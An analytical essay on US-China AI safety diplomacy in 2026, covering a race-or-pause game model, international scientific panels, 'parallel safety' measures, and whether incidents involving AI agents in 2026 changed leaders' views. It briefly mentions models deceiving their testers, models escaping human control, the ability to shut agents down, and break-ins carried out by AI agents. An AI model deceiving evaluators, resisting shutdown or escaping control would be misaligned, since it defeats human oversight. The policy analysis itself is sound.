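| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first setting, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. The outcome depends on trust only between those values, a region Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world. Diplomacy and signals of intention determine what happens only in this region.

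The researchers assume that C is an objective fact and the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to later work. But their thresholds suggest what would happen if beliefs differed. Suppose one state puts C at 5 and an equally capable rival puts it at 1. The rival races whatever the first state does. The first state would have paused alongside a cautious rival, but 5 is below the 8.9 needed for it to pause alone, so it races too. One sceptical state is therefore enough to start a race unless the other puts C high enough to pause alone.

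The model also contradicts Trump's argument that a large lead is a reason to keep going. If the leader is 0.3 ahead in the first setting, it does better by pausing, whatever the value of C, because it still wins 82% of the time. The weaker state races unless C is at least 3.9. If the United States really is far ahead, it can be more cautious than Trump allows. But the Fudan analysis, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are nearly level.

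This result depends on how the model defines a "pause". A state that pauses in the model can still win, so pausing amounts to developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. A real moratorium would stop development, and nobody yet knows how to make slow development perfectly safe. The 15% figure is also a judgement, drawn from surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm as great. They cite open letters, American polls (in one, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe), Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration. This is good evidence of public concern, but it is out of date as evidence about governments, because the order is no longer in force and Biden's successor calls the warnings a hoax. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which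 campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and ran some of the polling.

### Scientific panels

If governments disagree about facts, a shared scientific assessment might bring them closer, and the International AI Safety Report is the main attempt at one. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, Britain provides its secretariat, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel comments on drafts. The panel has nominees from some 30 countries, including China, and from the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio and the writers have the final say, so no government can remove a finding it dislikes. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

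The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that scientists disagree about loss of control, which some consider implausible and others likely. This helps an official who wants to know what the evidence is, but an official who already thinks the danger is exaggerated can quote the same passage to support that view.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has broader membership. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. Their annual summary for the Dialogue must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

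There is little evidence that either body has changed a government's mind. The clearest sign of influence comes from China, where the essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global issue. The institute has long had ties to the Ministry of State Security, so people close to the government are reading the report. But the institute published the essay just before a summit at which Beijing agreed to talks, and it may have cited the report to support a decision China's leaders had already made.

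The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second, although the evidence about dangerous capabilities had grown in the meantime. The change of administration between the two reports seems to have influenced that decision more than the evidence did.

A panel can estimate how often models deceive their testers and compare that danger with misuse, but it can't settle disagreements about whether Xi or Trump is sincere. A warning signed by both Chinese and American scientists may still help a little, because it is harder to dismiss as one country's plan to hold back the other.

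### Cooperation without agreement on the danger

Some analysts think governments can cooperate without settling these arguments. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary. Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, responded to calls for a deal by saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His objection is strong against a mutual slowdown but weaker against measures that each country would want anyway.

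Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues for such measures, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two exchange technical lessons where that helps. Neither has to believe the other's promises, because its own safety work doesn't depend on them.

These arrangements work when a precaution is worth taking for a country's own benefit. Suppose protecting a model from thieves takes 1 unit of a country's resources and prevents an expected loss of 2 units. The country should protect its model whether or not its rival protects its own. Thieves might use the stolen model against either country, so the rival also benefits and has a reason to share what it knows about security. The same reasoning applies to checking whether a model would help someone make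 a biological weapon, or to being able to shut down an agent quickly.

Sheehan's parallel safety approach does not apply to precautions that are worthwhile only if the rival takes them too. A country that pauses for a long time before releasing a model could lose its lead, and parallel safety gives it no assurance that its rival will also wait. The approach avoids the trust problem by leaving out measures that require trust, including those Amodei asked for.

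Parallel work also reflects each government's own fears. China already makes most new public models pass tests before release, but many of those tests concern political content. According to figures from the research group Concordia AI, cited by The Korea Times, the number of frontier safety papers Chinese researchers published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year. If Washington concentrates on terrorists and Beijing on social stability, both could improve their own safety and still neglect the risk that a model escapes human control.

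### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments something more concrete than forecasts to consider, and may have contributed to their September agreement to set up an incident channel. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that the White House announced the agreement even though Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

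Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, before OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal or Hugging Face, so those incidents cannot have started it. Officials seem instead to have reacted to a jump in what a model could do for an attacker. Before the May summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", and the Chinese institute's essay used Anthropic's Mythos as its example of rapid progress.

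Trump's public position hardly moved in September. The week the Australian and other incidents were in the news, he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. On 24 September, the day before the White House announced the channel, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. Xi's remarks during the visit do not confirm this. Mint reports that he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Two days later Trump said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A president with that view may accept a warning line for emergencies but has little reason to support regular disclosure.

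By November Trump was promising "joint guardrails". The incidents may have helped change his language, but so may the wish for a successful summit or pressure from American voters, who had made AI a major election issue. Without published details of the guardrails, it is hard to tell whether he had changed his estimate of the danger or only his language.

Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, and thinks that cyberattacks and runaway systems are the fears the two countries share most. Concordia AI likewise finds that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI can say to what it can do, as companies release more agents. But Chen's September essay described powerful American models as weapons for hostile forces, and after Shenzhen, Bessent blamed Chinese models for every AI-based attack. Despite a year of accidents, both men described the danger as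 coming mainly from the other country.
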